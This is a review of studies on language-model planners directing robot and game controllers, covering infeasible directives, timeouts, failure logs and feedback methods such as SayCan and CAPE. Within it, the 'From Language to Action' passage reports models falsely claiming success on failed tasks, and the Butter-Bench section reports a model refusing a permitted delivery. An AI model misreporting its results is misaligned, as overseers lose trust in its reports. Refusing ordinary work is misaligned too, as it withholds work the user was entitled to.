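The harm might be smaller than this suggests, because this controller also trained on the game's own rewards and may do something useful anyway. Tang and colleagues don't report a test with impossible directives, so the size of the harm is unknown. They compared three rules for timing new directives in Minecraft. Issuing a new directive every 16 steps limits the harm from a bad one, but it scored lowest, at 9.6 with GPT-4o. Letting the planner interrupt when it was uncertain, at least 32 steps after its last directive, scored 10.75.

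Other designs give control back to the planner in more ways. The monitor in *LexiconVLA* (2026), a robot system, reviews a directive that has run too long or produced no movement, and can continue, retry or replan. It allows at most four replans per episode, fewer than DEPS needed to obtain its diamond. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), an agent for open-world games, treats the controller's signal as only a possible end point. It checks the screen afterwards and can record the result as "interrupted" if it can confirm neither success nor failure. This check guards against a false signal, but if the controller sent no signal, the system would still need some other trigger.

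Robot software can have the same gap. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), the robot's movements trigger the completion check, for instance when the gripper seems to have grasped something. The controller continues until a timeout unless the check confirms success. If there is no object to grasp, the check might never run.

### Stale directives and waiting

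When Instruct-to-Act plans in parallel with the controller in Minecraft, a new directive arrives an average of 51 steps (about two and a half seconds of play) after the stop signal. If the controller waits for the planner instead, it is blocked for about 35 steps on average. Planning in parallel is still faster overall, at 37.5 steps per second versus 13.4.

In Overcooked, the delay averaged 165 steps. In that time, a partner could pick up the last onion, making the directive "fetch the onion" contextually infeasible before it arrives. Delay may also explain some of the duplicated assignments, since each planner could be using a view of the kitchen from before its partner started. The paper doesn't test this.

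The Minecraft delay is long compared with the directives. Tang and colleagues labelled stretches of play for training that lasted at most 20 steps. If directives take about as long in actual play, the controller spends most of its time between finishing one directive and receiving the next. According to the text, the controller continues with its old directive during this gap, but in the pseudocode the directive is cleared and the controller acts by itself. Either way, the planner's influence would be limited, which could be one reason changing the planner made so little difference in several games.

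### Swaps in robot simulators

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) changed one component at a time in a simulator of a two-armed robot (*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*). They ran 1,000 trials of up to two minutes each for every type of task. Gemini 2.5 planners of three sizes performed about equally well when they could reason before answering, and worse when reasoning was turned off. Changing the controller had a large effect. The worst controller was a small one with extra training in the same simulator, probably because that training made it less responsive to changes in wording.

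The same pattern held with other models in LIBERO. Qwen3-VL planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded 76%, 71% and 73% of the time. With the same kind of planner, a π₀.₅ controller succeeded 73% of the time, but only 32% when trained on a single instruction.

Even so, better planning can improve results without changing the controller. On long tasks, one controller succeeded 25% of the time by itself, 41% with a simple planner and 67% with the best planning set-up, which also used information from the simulator about which objects were touching. The rule for ending a directive also mattered. Long fixed intervals led to timeouts on tasks with several steps, so Hu and colleagues recommend intervals of 4 to 8 seconds. Having the planner predict how long each directive would take worked worst of the three rules they tried.

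*LADDER* (2026) tests a robot's planner most directly, by replacing its directives with correct ones. Its 145 simulated tasks each require 1 to 10 pick-and-place steps. The controller alone succeeded in about 11% of episodes, and the best systems with a language-model planner succeeded in about 25%. With correct directives and perfect knowledge of when each was complete, the same controller succeeded in only 29.6%. Better planning and completion checking together could therefore raise the best systems' success rate by only four or five percentage points.

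Valid directives can evidently waste a lot of time too. The controller often used most of its budget moving aimlessly or trying to reach the object, and in half of the failed episodes, it completed nothing after the first 28% of the budget. A system that kept retrying an early directive also never reached the later ones.

Replacing the learned controller with programmed movements, while keeping the planning model, raised success from about 25% to 40%. An agent that used GPT-6 Astra with programmed movements reached 62%. Both setups with programmed movements had exact depth measurements from the simulator, which the learned controller didn't, so better information may explain part of the gain.

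The tasks in *LADDER*, such as moving carrots onto plates, give a planner little opportunity to make a mistake like leaving out the stone pickaxe. The instructions nearly always name the objects, which are on the table, and no task requires an unfamiliar rule. The best models split 93% of the instructions into the correct steps, although none described the full state of the scene correctly more than 71% of the time.

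### Assigning the blame

*Alpha* (2026) compared a scripted planner with a language model in 75 matched pairs of robot trials. The scripted planner succeeded in 64% of its trials and the language model in 44%. The whole gap came from 15 pairs in which the experimenters had corrupted the planner's output; the scripted planner succeeded in all 15 and the language model in none. In the other 60 pairs, which had ordinary conditions or physical faults, the two planners had identical results.

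The planner and controller also have to be compatible. In *Topological Necessities* (2026), which doesn't use a language model, a controller's score fell from 79.6 to 12.8 when it received intermediate waypoints, a kind of goal it hadn't trained on. The paper's other tests found that the waypoints and the controller could each work when suitably paired, so the low score alone doesn't show that either was at fault. A language-model planner may likewise appear poor because it phrases valid directives in a way the controller doesn't recognise.

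The planner can also be the bottleneck. *Mind the Gap* (2026) traces the main failure in a block-pushing task to the subgoals of a learned planner, again not a language model. When states from recorded runs of the task replaced those subgoals, the same controller succeeded 73% of the time.

Without a swap, researchers have to infer the cause of a failure from a record of the run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes a rule for software agents that get stuck in a loop. The rule attributes the failure to the planner if it repeats essentially the same command after several errors, and to the executor if the planner tries valid alternatives that keep failing. This would fit the planner that kept predicting eight oak logs for charcoal, but it would wrongly fault a planner that repeats "mine three iron ore" to the DEPS controller, which fails at this valid directive five times out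 of six. A bare failure report is the same in both cases, so the rule needs to be combined with a test of whether the directive was possible.

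## Run logs that show how failed directives use up an episode

A run log lists the directives in order, the environment's response to each, and how the run ended. Researchers can use it to work out how many steps a bad directive used, whether the planner repeated it, and how much of the episode was left afterwards.

### A failed search for a pot

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 vision-language models in four simulated environments and printed several failed runs. In one, the planner had 20 steps to get as close as possible to a pot in a kitchen. It could move a short distance in four directions, turn left or right, and tilt the camera up or down. There was no learned controller, so each directive took one step and the simulator immediately reported whether the directive was valid.

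| Steps | Actions | Planner's reasoning or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five moves forward | The pot was out of view, so the planner explored until a countertop blocked it |
| 6 | Left | It took the countertop as a sign that the pot was near, ahead and slightly to the left |
| 7–12 | Forward, left, left, camera up, left, camera down | The countertop still blocked the way |
| 13–14 | Back, right | It retreated |
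| 15–18 | Turn right, forward, turn left, turn left | It looked around |
| 19–20 | Two moves forward | It saw the pot, wrote that it should go around the obstacles, and ran out of steps |

The simulator rejected at least four moves, apparently the forward and leftward ones in steps 7 to 11. Those rejections used a fifth of the budget. Several valid steps also achieved little, because the planner tilted the camera up and then down, and turned right and then back left.

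Yang and colleagues call this a reasoning error because the planner identified the countertop as an obstacle but didn't try to go around it. The prompt may have contributed, because it recommends moving forward and sideways and allows turning only after the target is lost from view.

Rejected moves don't always make a run fail. In a successful run with the same instruction, obstacles repeatedly blocked GPT-4o's moves to the left. GPT-4o turned after losing sight of the pot, found it again, and finished on step 17.

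### Limits and failure messages

EmbodiedBench allows 30 steps for household tasks, 20 for navigation and 15 for moving objects with a robot arm. It also stops a run after more than 10 invalid actions, or when the planner wrongly treats the task as complete and returns an empty plan. Stopping early saves computation, but it also means a planner that issues many infeasible directives may never reach the step limit.

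The average run lengths suggest that this happened often. GPT-4o succeeded on 56% of the tasks in one household environment and used 16.3 steps per run on average. If every failed run had lasted 30 steps, the successful ones would have averaged fewer than six. That is implausibly short, since a sixth of the tasks typically need more than 15 steps. Many of the failed runs must therefore have ended early.

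When an action fails in a household task, EmbodiedBench may give a specific reason, such as that the robot can't pick something up because it is already holding another object. When Yang and colleagues removed this feedback, success on 50 basic tasks fell by 10 percentage points (five tasks) for GPT-4o and 8 points (four tasks) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing the ten worked examples from the prompt lowered success more, from 64% and 72%, respectively, to around 40%.

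In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the planner gets less information. When an action fails, the planner receives a message that it was "invalid or unreachable". The limits are 20 steps in VirtualHome and 55 in ALFWorld. In one example, the planner walks to a wineglass, picks it up, walks to a dishwasher and tries to put the glass inside, but the action fails, presumably because the dishwasher is closed. The message doesn't mention the door, so the planner has to work out whether to open the dishwasher, move closer or choose another action.

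### How runs end

Albinhassan and colleagues also recorded how each run ended. Their planners saw the scene through a camera and chose one action at a time. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3.5, as shares of all tasks:

| Environment | Model size | Success | Too many failed actions | Step limit | Planner stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 4B | 5.5% | 16.0% | 71.5% | 7.0% |
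| VirtualHome | 9B | 10.0% | 13.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| VirtualHome | 27B | 62.5% | 0.5% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | 4B | 1.5% | 64.9% | 32.1% | 1.5% |
| ALFWorld | 9B | 6.0% | 40.3% | 35.1% | 18.7% |
| ALFWorld | 27B | 26.9% | 14.9% | 44.8% | 13.4% |

In ALFWorld, the largest model succeeded far more often than the smallest, but it also reached the step limit more often. The smallest model usually made too many failed actions to reach it.

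A second set of measurements covers what happened after an action failed. A loop here means at least five identical requests in a row, or six steps alternating between two actions.

| Environment | Model size | Tasks with a failed action | Of these, eventually completed | Failed actions repeated at once | Tasks with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 4B | 64.5% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 45.5% |
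| VirtualHome | 9B | 53.5% | 9.3% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| VirtualHome | 27B | 29.0% | 37.9% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| ALFWorld | 4B | 73.9% | 1.0% | 71.8% | 94.8% |
| ALFWorld | 9B | 79.9% | 5.6% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| ALFWorld | 27B | 75.4% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 42.5% |

The smallest model immediately repeated about three-quarters of its failed actions, despite the message's instruction to try something different. The largest model rarely did so in VirtualHome but still got into a loop in 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks.

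Together, the tables show that many runs fail without any infeasible actions. The 27B model failed 75 of the 200 VirtualHome tasks. It had a failed action in 58 tasks but still completed 22 of them, so 36 of the failures included a failed action. The other 39 failures, just over half, contained only valid actions. In ALFWorld, the same calculation gives 23 of 98 failures with only valid actions. Counting every step-limit ending as the result of an infeasible directive would exaggerate the problem, especially in VirtualHome.

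Another experiment tests the effect of infeasible actions more directly. The 27B model wrote a complete plan from facts gathered in an earlier search of the home. When a PDDL model blocked every action whose preconditions didn't hold, success rose from 61% to 98.5% in VirtualHome, but only from 15% to 32% in ALFWorld, so an agent can evidently take only feasible actions and still fail to reach the goal. Adding a search through possible plans raised the ALFWorld figure to 95.5%.

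Two models with similar success rates can fail in different ways. Embodied-R1.5 and RoboBrain 2.0 were both built for embodied tasks, but Embodied-R1.5 completed only 6% of ALFWorld tasks and RoboBrain 2.0 only 10%. Embodied-R1.5 reached the step limit in 69% of tasks, while RoboBrain 2.0 ended 68% of its tasks with too many failed actions.

### Timeouts in newer agents

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, recorded the endings of 400 simulated robot runs in LIBERO. The planner, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose among 44 tools for tasks such as locating objects, planning a grasp and moving the arm. It succeeded in 56 runs. The 344 failures ended as follows:

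| Ending | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Episode timeout | 215 | 62.5% |
| Request for human help, which nobody answered | 66 | 19.2% |
| Limit on planner turns | 35 | 10.2% |
| Planner reported its status without completing the task | 24 | 7.0% |
| Simulator fault or other ending | 4 | 1.2% |

Failed runs averaged 45.5 planner turns and 31 minutes, compared with 30.7 turns and 17 minutes for successful ones. Chen and colleagues warn that these endings don't establish a cause. Task difficulty and the limits also affect how long a run takes. The help requests are ambiguous too, since a planner may ask for help because it has correctly recognised that it is stuck.

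However, the choice of planning model does affect how many tasks are solved. With a simpler set of three tools, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 21 of 130 LIBERO tasks on the first attempt, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.

*Mind2Act World* (2026) includes even newer models and sets two limits for robot tasks, one of 150 decisions and one on simulated time. Each model had 900 runs:

| Model | Planner stopped | Decision limit | Simulated-time limit | Environment recorded completion |
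|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 460 | 29 | 75 | 336 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 385 | 286 | 94 | 134 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 829 | 0 | 6 | 65 |

DeepSeek hit a limit in 42% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 12% and Gemini in less than 1%. Gemini usually ended the run itself, after an average of about 33 decisions, and the environment recorded completion in only 7% of its runs, so its low figure isn't evidence of better planning. A recorded completion doesn't guarantee a full score, so researchers need to consider how a run ended together with its score.

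The limit that a run reaches first helps narrow down the problem. A run that reaches the 150-decision limit with simulated time left probably contains many short, unproductive directives. A run that uses up the simulated time after a few decisions is more likely to contain long movements or waits.

Some published failure categories are too broad to show how many runs timed out. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), for example, gives one combined figure, 61% to 65% of failures, for runs in which the model writes text when it should act and runs in which it makes no progress or times out.

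### From the order of events to a cause

Yang and colleagues examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs to find the causes. In the household tasks, they attributed 55% of errors to planning, 41% to reasoning and 4% to perception. The most common specific errors were missing steps (23%) and invalid actions (22%). They define invalid actions as attempts at physically impossible interactions. In another 17% of errors, the planner failed to recognise an earlier mistake or adapt its plan to the feedback, and in 13% it stopped before the task was complete.

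Missing steps and invalid actions make up 45% of these errors, so infeasible directives were probably common. But a missing step doesn't always produce an infeasible directive. In one printed run, the planner kept handling the first book when it should have looked for a second, but its actions broke no rule. With the robot arm, inaccurate gripper positions caused the largest group of errors (44%).

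The result also depends on which error is counted. *EmbodiedLab* attributes a failed run to its first decisive error, the earliest uncorrected error after which the run could no longer succeed. If a Minecraft planner left out the stone pickaxe, corrected this in time, and then ran out of steps because of another error, the rule would attribute the failure to the later error. Applying the rule requires judging whether the run could still have succeeded, which may not be clear from the log alone.

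For 2,535 failed runs, *TARSphere* (2026) records the first required outcome that each run missed and, separately, the main reason it failed. A model helped assign the reasons by analysing the recorded actions and camera images. Errors in using the robot's tools accounted for 53% of Qwen3.7-Plus failures, while errors in tracking the task accounted for 49% of Qwen3.8-27B failures. In one task, the robot had to go somewhere, get an answer and report it. Claude Sonnet 5 got the answer but used up its budget recovering from a problem before it reported back. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 marked the plan as complete without getting or reporting an answer.

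### Detecting a stall

An agent can also use its log during the run, as XENON's stall detector does. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) uses a more general signal, a progress score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigns after every action. Every three steps, the agent makes small revisions to its written instructions. If five scores in a row fall below 4, the agent looks for the underlying cause and writes a new plan of one to three subgoals. It then follows this plan for five steps without further revisions.

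They print an ALFWorld run in which the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet:

1. In the first four steps, the agent went to the fridge, took the tomato and tried to heat it with a stove. This was a domain-ignorant directive, because heating in ALFWorld requires a microwave. The progress scores were 2, 2, 1 and 1.
2. At step 5, the agent diagnosed the problem and planned to use the microwave. The printed run lists only four low scores before this point, although the rule requires five.
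3. In steps 6 to 9, it heated the tomato in the microwave, and the scores rose from 6 to 9.
4. By step 11, the tomato was in the cabinet.

The main experiments allowed 15 steps, so waiting for five low scores uses at least a third of the episode. The agent in this run still had four steps left. Its diagnosis included the correct rule about the microwave, so the model apparently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it.

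Kadu and Krishnan tested the two kinds of correction separately on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with ten runs of the full set:

| Version | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Diagnosis only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Small revisions only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both | 88.1% | 75.4% |

Adding diagnosis to the small revisions raised success by 19 percentage points for GPT-5 and 14 for Qwen. The full system uses many more model calls than the version without correction, but extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A search method that used about 40% more calls reached only 72.7% success with Qwen, even with a worked example in its prompt.

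A longer episode helped only up to a point. With GPT-5, success rose from 56% with 5 steps to 76% with 10 and 88% with 15, but reached only 90% with 20. This resembles the earlier time-budget example, in which extra time doesn't help a planner that keeps making the same mistake. In 21 of 33 sampled failures with Qwen, the agent lacked information about which appliance or piece of furniture an action required. It could detect that the food wasn't getting hot, but not that heating it required a microwave. In eight others, the agent didn't reach the right place in time, and in four, the scoring model rewarded irrelevant actions.

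### Returning to a checkpoint

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a way to undo its mistakes in Atari games. It divides part of *Montezuma's Revenge* into eight ordered subgoals, such as climbing a ladder, crossing a rope and getting a key. A program checks the real game state after each action and saves a checkpoint when the agent completes the next subgoal. If the agent makes no progress for a set number of steps, or the game resets, the program restores the last checkpoint.

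Returning to a checkpoint can repair damage that replanning can't. A Minecraft character that had broken the only nearby iron ore with a wooden pickaxe would get the ore back. But the planner receives only the current state, the completed subgoals and a preview of each action's result. It has no record of the failed attempt, so it could make the same choice again after returning to the checkpoint.

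With Qwen3-Coder as the planner, the agent completed five of the eight subgoals, and it did equally well with two other sources of previews. All these runs used checkpoints, so the result doesn't measure how much the checkpoints helped. Physical robots have no equivalent way to restore a broken cup or a spilled drink.

### Replanning too often

DEPS needed many rounds of replanning for its hardest tasks, but an agent can also replan before a sound directive has had time to work. Kadu and Krishnan's five-step pause is meant to prevent this, since scores may still be low when the agent starts a good new plan. When they triggered a diagnosis after three low scores instead of five, GPT-5's success rate fell from 88.1% to 84.3%, a small drop of about five tasks out of 134.

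Extra checking can also use up the episode. Chen and colleagues gave their planner written guidance taken from its own successful runs of the same tasks. With the guidance, the planner used more turns, timed out more often, and succeeded in 1 of 30 runs, compared with 4 of 30 without it. The difference in success could be due to chance. They observe that most of their attempted improvements added checks or recovery rules without improving the robot's perception or control, so the planner spent more turns on the same underlying problem.

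A planner can save time by sending several directives at once. In EmbodiedBench's robot-arm tasks, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 plans and 12.9 actions per run. But the later actions in each plan depend on an observation made before the first action. If the first action knocks a block over, the next may send the gripper to where the block used to be. EmbodiedBench reduces this problem by asking for a new plan after an invalid action, but closing the gripper on empty space may count as valid.

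### When the world changes during planning

A directive can also become infeasible while the planner is still generating it. In Tang and colleagues' Overcooked tests, this could happen if a partner took the last onion. The directive would then fail even though the planner had broken no rule and invented no object.

Many simulators don't show the effect of slow planning. In Albinhassan and colleagues' tests, the simulated home changes only when the agent acts, so a planner can run for a minute without using any of its 20 or 55 steps. The same planner might do much worse in a home where people keep moving things.

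A longer delay can make a directive much more likely to be infeasible by the time it arrives. Chen and colleagues' failed runs took about 41 seconds per turn, including the time for tools and movement. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner takes 41 seconds to issue each directive, and that events in a busy kitchen would make a given directive infeasible once every five minutes on average. If these events are equally likely at any moment, the chance that a directive is still feasible after d seconds is e^(−d/300), which is about 87% for 41 seconds and over 99% for 2 seconds. The chance that ten directives in a row are all still feasible on arrival is about 25% with a 41-second delay and 94% with a 2-second delay.

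Chen and colleagues require a new observation after every action that changes the world, which keeps the planner from relying on a view that its own last action has made outdated. The world can still change after that observation, while the planner is generating its next directive. To catch such changes, the system would need to recheck the directive's preconditions just before the controller starts.

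A log can show this kind of failure only if it records when the planner received its observation and when the controller received the directive. Otherwise, "pick up the onion" looks the same whether the onion disappeared during planning or was never there. When a person changes the task during a run, *TARSphere* similarly traces whether the change reached the model, whether the model revised its goal, and whether the robot completed the new task. This distinguishes a message that never arrived from one that the model failed to act on.

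## Trials on physical robots and timeouts in robot software

### Scoring a skill by its chance of success

A robot can check a directive just before the controller starts by estimating, from the current camera image, how likely the controller is to succeed. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system that did this on a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The language model scored every skill on the list as a possible next step instead of writing directives freely, so it couldn't produce an unparseable one.

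For an instruction i and a state s, SayCan chooses the skill with the highest product:

P(the skill is the right next step | i) × P(the skill succeeds | s)

The language model supplies the first number. The second, called the affordance, comes from a network that predicts from the camera image whether a skill will succeed. For picking up objects, Ahn and colleagues rescaled the network's output v to (v − 0.2)/0.3 and limited the result to the range 0 to 1.

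The controller learned by imitating demonstrations, and the researchers excluded any that human raters had marked as infeasible. The affordance network was trained with reinforcement learning on roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so it could learn something about impossible directives that the controller could not.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the robot is five metres from the sponge with an empty gripper. The language-model scores below are invented, as are the chances of success for the first two skills:

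| Skill | Language-model score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| Done | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge", which is contextually infeasible from five metres away, but SayCan chooses "find a sponge". The chances for the last two skills are constants from the real system. Ahn and colleagues gave "done" a small value so that the robot would stop when no other skill was feasible. They treated putting an object down as always possible and relied on the language model to suggest it only after a pick. As a result, "put down the sponge" outranks "pick up the sponge" in this example, although the gripper is empty.

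The "find a sponge" skill has a similar weakness. The robot already had the location of every object, so it only drove to stored coordinates. The score would have stayed high even if somebody had taken the sponge away.

### Planning and execution errors in SayCan

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, and in a real one. Human raters judged the plan and the result separately:

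| | Mock kitchen | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 84% | 81% |
| Task completed | 74% | 60% |

In the mock kitchen, planning errors account for 16 percentage points of failure and execution errors for another 10. In the real kitchen, the figures are 19 and 21. Moving to an unfamiliar room increased planning failures only slightly but roughly doubled execution failures.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model, which often stopped too early on long tasks, and 35% to wrong affordances. Of the 16 incorrect plans in the mock kitchen, that is about ten due to the language model and six due to affordances.

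Without affordances, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on where the robot was or what it was holding. The system planned seven of these correctly with affordances and two without.

The affordance score covers only the next skill, and SayCan adds that skill to the prompt whether or not it worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, the language model continues as if the robot had picked it up. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

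In their drawer tasks, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks, mainly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The affordance for these skills was a simple rule that every drawer action is possible if the robot is beside the drawer. "Put the coke in the drawer" therefore had a high score even when the opening was too narrow.

### Reporting failures to the planner

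*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added written feedback to SayCan in the same kind of kitchen. A detector compared images from before and after each skill, and the system added "success: no" to the prompt if the skill seemed to have failed. Another version also listed the objects in view.

People disturbed the robot in some runs to make skills fail. The experiment had 120 runs in total:

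| Task type | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving objects between places, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All runs, disturbed or not | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Each of the first three rows is based on few runs, so the exact percentages mean little. The overall rise from 31% to 60% is more convincing, and it is consistent with a separate experiment in which a robot arm stacked blocks and sorted objects. The arm succeeded 20% of the time with one look at the start, 40% to 45% with either kind of feedback, and 90% with both.

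The examples in the kitchen prompt suggest why the two kinds of feedback complement each other. In one, the robot twice fails to pick up a bottle of water, and the planner repeats the directive until it works. In another, the object list contains no water, and the planner switches to a grapefruit soda. Repeating the directive makes sense after the gripper slips, but not when the bottle is absent.

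A planner may also need information about the controller's limits. In one demonstration, the robot tried to put a purple block in a bowl, but the researchers had made the block too heavy to lift. After a person wrote that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one. The original directive was beyond-skill, and the person's message gave the cause, which a failure report would have left out.

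The feedback can be wrong. When the detector misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step. When it reports a false success, the planner continues as if the step had succeeded. Huang, Xia and colleagues reduced false successes by adding a second network, which had to pick out the intended skill from all those the robot might have performed.

In the kitchen trials, people supplied the object lists, so the results are probably better than a fully automatic system would have achieved. In a check on ten runs, one object detector missed 28% of the objects. Even with accurate feedback, the planner sometimes called for objects that weren't there.

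### Naming the unmet precondition

A more specific message can name the precondition that wasn't met. Raman, Cohen and colleagues, in *CAPE*, tested this idea in VirtualHome and with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. The name stands for "corrective actions from precondition errors", and the method works as follows:

1. A GPT-3 model writes the next step, and a second model matches it to one of the robot's skills.
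2. Software checks the skill's preconditions, which people have written in advance, against the current state.
3. If a precondition doesn't hold, the system adds an error message to the plan so far and prompts the model for a corrective step.
4. The system checks the corrective step in the same way, then continues with the plan.

In one Spot task, the robot had to gather things for a run. The first step was to walk to some shoes, but the robot was sitting, so the language model added "stand up". Later, the plan called for an energy drink while the robot's only gripper held a cap. The model proposed putting the cap on the door, but the robot wasn't near the door, so the model added a step to walk there. The model had no list of preconditions and had to work out each repair from the error message and the earlier steps.

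Raman and colleagues compared error messages with three levels of detail. The first indicates only that the task failed. The second names the action and object, as in "I cannot pick up the drink". The third adds the cause, such as "because I am already holding the cap". In a fourth version, the prompt also includes three examples of errors and their corrections.

For comparison, one method simply tried the model's other suggestions until one was feasible. Another was a version of SayCan with perfect information about which actions were possible. Human judges decided whether each plan would achieve its task:

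| Method | Spot: judged correct | Spot: fully executable | VirtualHome: judged correct | VirtualHome: fully executable | VirtualHome: errors resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without feedback | 17% | 42% | 38% | 73% | – |
| Other suggestions, no message | 13% | 75% | 39% | 76% | 4% |
| "Failed" | 18% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 26% |
| Failed action named | 20% | 75% | 42% | 98% | 33% |
| Cause named | 32% | 100% | 43% | 98% | 42% |
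| Cause named, with examples | 45% | 100% | 47% | 99% | 64% |
| SayCan with perfect affordances | 28% | 83% | 29% | 100% | – |

The last column comes from the paper's counts of resolved and unresolved errors. An error counts as resolved if the plan gets past the failed step before another error occurs. This column is the best evidence that detail matters, because it covers hundreds of errors and rises with each addition. Naming the cause raised the share resolved from 26% to 42%, and the examples had a larger effect.

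The judges' verdicts in VirtualHome barely changed with the level of detail in the failure message. A planner that receives only "failed" can try again until it finds a feasible step, but a feasible plan may still do the wrong thing. With perfect affordances, all of SayCan's VirtualHome plans were executable, but only 29% of the judges' verdicts were favourable. Raman and colleagues explain that restricting the model to feasible actions can prevent it from reaching the goal, since the action that would remove an obstacle may score too low.

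Raman and colleagues explain that restricting the model to feasible actions can prevent it from reaching the goal, because the action that would remove an obstacle may score too low.

The Spot results cover only 12 cases, six tasks in each of two rooms. The percentages fit 60 verdicts, five for each plan, so the rise from 18% to 32% is a difference of eight verdicts. The judges also agreed only weakly with one another.

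Raman and colleagues assumed that every skill works whenever its preconditions hold. Their figures therefore measure the plans and don't reflect execution failures such as a slipping gripper or a blocked path. Precondition messages, like the interactive methods tested in SIMMER, also can't reveal a mistake that breaks no precondition.

### Trials with later models

In *From Language to Action*, the simulated study in which agents tried to shelve a television, the robot's tools reported specific problems, such as that the robot was already holding an object or that a shelf was occupied. The models usually replanned after such a report without human help, though sometimes only after several failed attempts.

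In the harder task, the robot had to swap a mug and a cube, which required putting one of them down somewhere else first. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in all 16 runs, DeepSeek V3.1 in 76% of 306, Qwen3 Coder in 66% of 320 and GPT-4.1 in 44% of 81. The three models that failed some runs often reported success anyway, and DeepSeek did so every time it failed. The system stored these reports as memories for later tasks, so a false report could mislead the planner again.

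*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on a physical robot with very little low-level control that could account for failures. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, was a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The planner could drive, turn, take photos, send messages, or give map coordinates to the robot's navigation software. All six tasks involved delivering butter in an office, and each model tried each task five times.

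Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 40% of runs, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. People who controlled the robot through the same tools averaged 95%. Each model had 30 runs, so the top two differ by only one run, but the gap between people and models is too large to be chance. All these models date from 2025, so the results don't show how well planners from late 2026 would do.

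One task limited each movement to four metres, so the planner had to divide the route to the kitchen into stages. The models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls in between. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck. Each failed directive moved the robot slightly, and it eventually drifted around the corner to within four metres of the kitchen.

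The planners also misjudged what the robot could do. Before the prompt mentioned wheels, one planner gave a beyond-skill directive by trying to send the robot down a flight of stairs. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and declined to deliver butter because the robot had no arms, although the prompt specified that people would put things on its tray.

During development, the charging dock malfunctioned while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot, and each attempt to dock ended in an uninformative timeout error. The model suggested that the dock might be out of view and recommended that a person check it. But the program kept sending the same instruction to dock, and the model's replies, which it numbered into the twenties, turned into jokes and mock error reports. The model had correctly recognised that it needed help, so the loop was partly the fault of the surrounding software.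 Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behaviour with newer models.

### Limiting recovery attempts

A limit on retries can prevent such a loop. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) included one in EMERGE-Policy, a robot system whose planner uses a GPT-5.6-generation coding model. Each subgoal names a target, an intended change, and a test for completion. If the test fails, a separate agent reports the evidence, the type of failure, any changes to the scene, and a likely cause if it can infer one. The planner then adds a recovery subgoal, such as picking up a dropped cup. If recovery keeps failing, for example twice in a row, the planner revises the whole plan.

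If each attempt took a minute, the system would spend about three minutes on an impossible subgoal before revising the plan, one for the original attempt and two for recovery. The limit doesn't cap the total time, because a revised plan can contain the same mistake.

In 100 trials on a physical robot, the system successfully stacked paper cups into a pyramid about 94% of the time. In 30 further trials, the experimenters interrupted the robot and took apart what it had built, and it still succeeded 86% of the time. This is good evidence that the complete system can recover from a disturbance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the retry limit.

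Recovery also takes time. In simulated LIBERO tasks, EMERGE-Policy succeeded 98.8% of the time with π₀.₅ as its controller, compared with 96.8% for π₀.₅ alone. But Fang and colleagues raised the step limit to allow for the extra planning and checking, so some of this small gain may come from the longer episodes.

### How navigation software detects a stuck robot

Many robots already have software that reports failures. The TurtleBot in Butter-Bench runs ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for connecting a robot's programs, and Nav2 is the standard navigation system for ROS 2. The Nav2 documentation describes the safeguards, but not how often they are triggered on working robots or how often they stop a sound directive.

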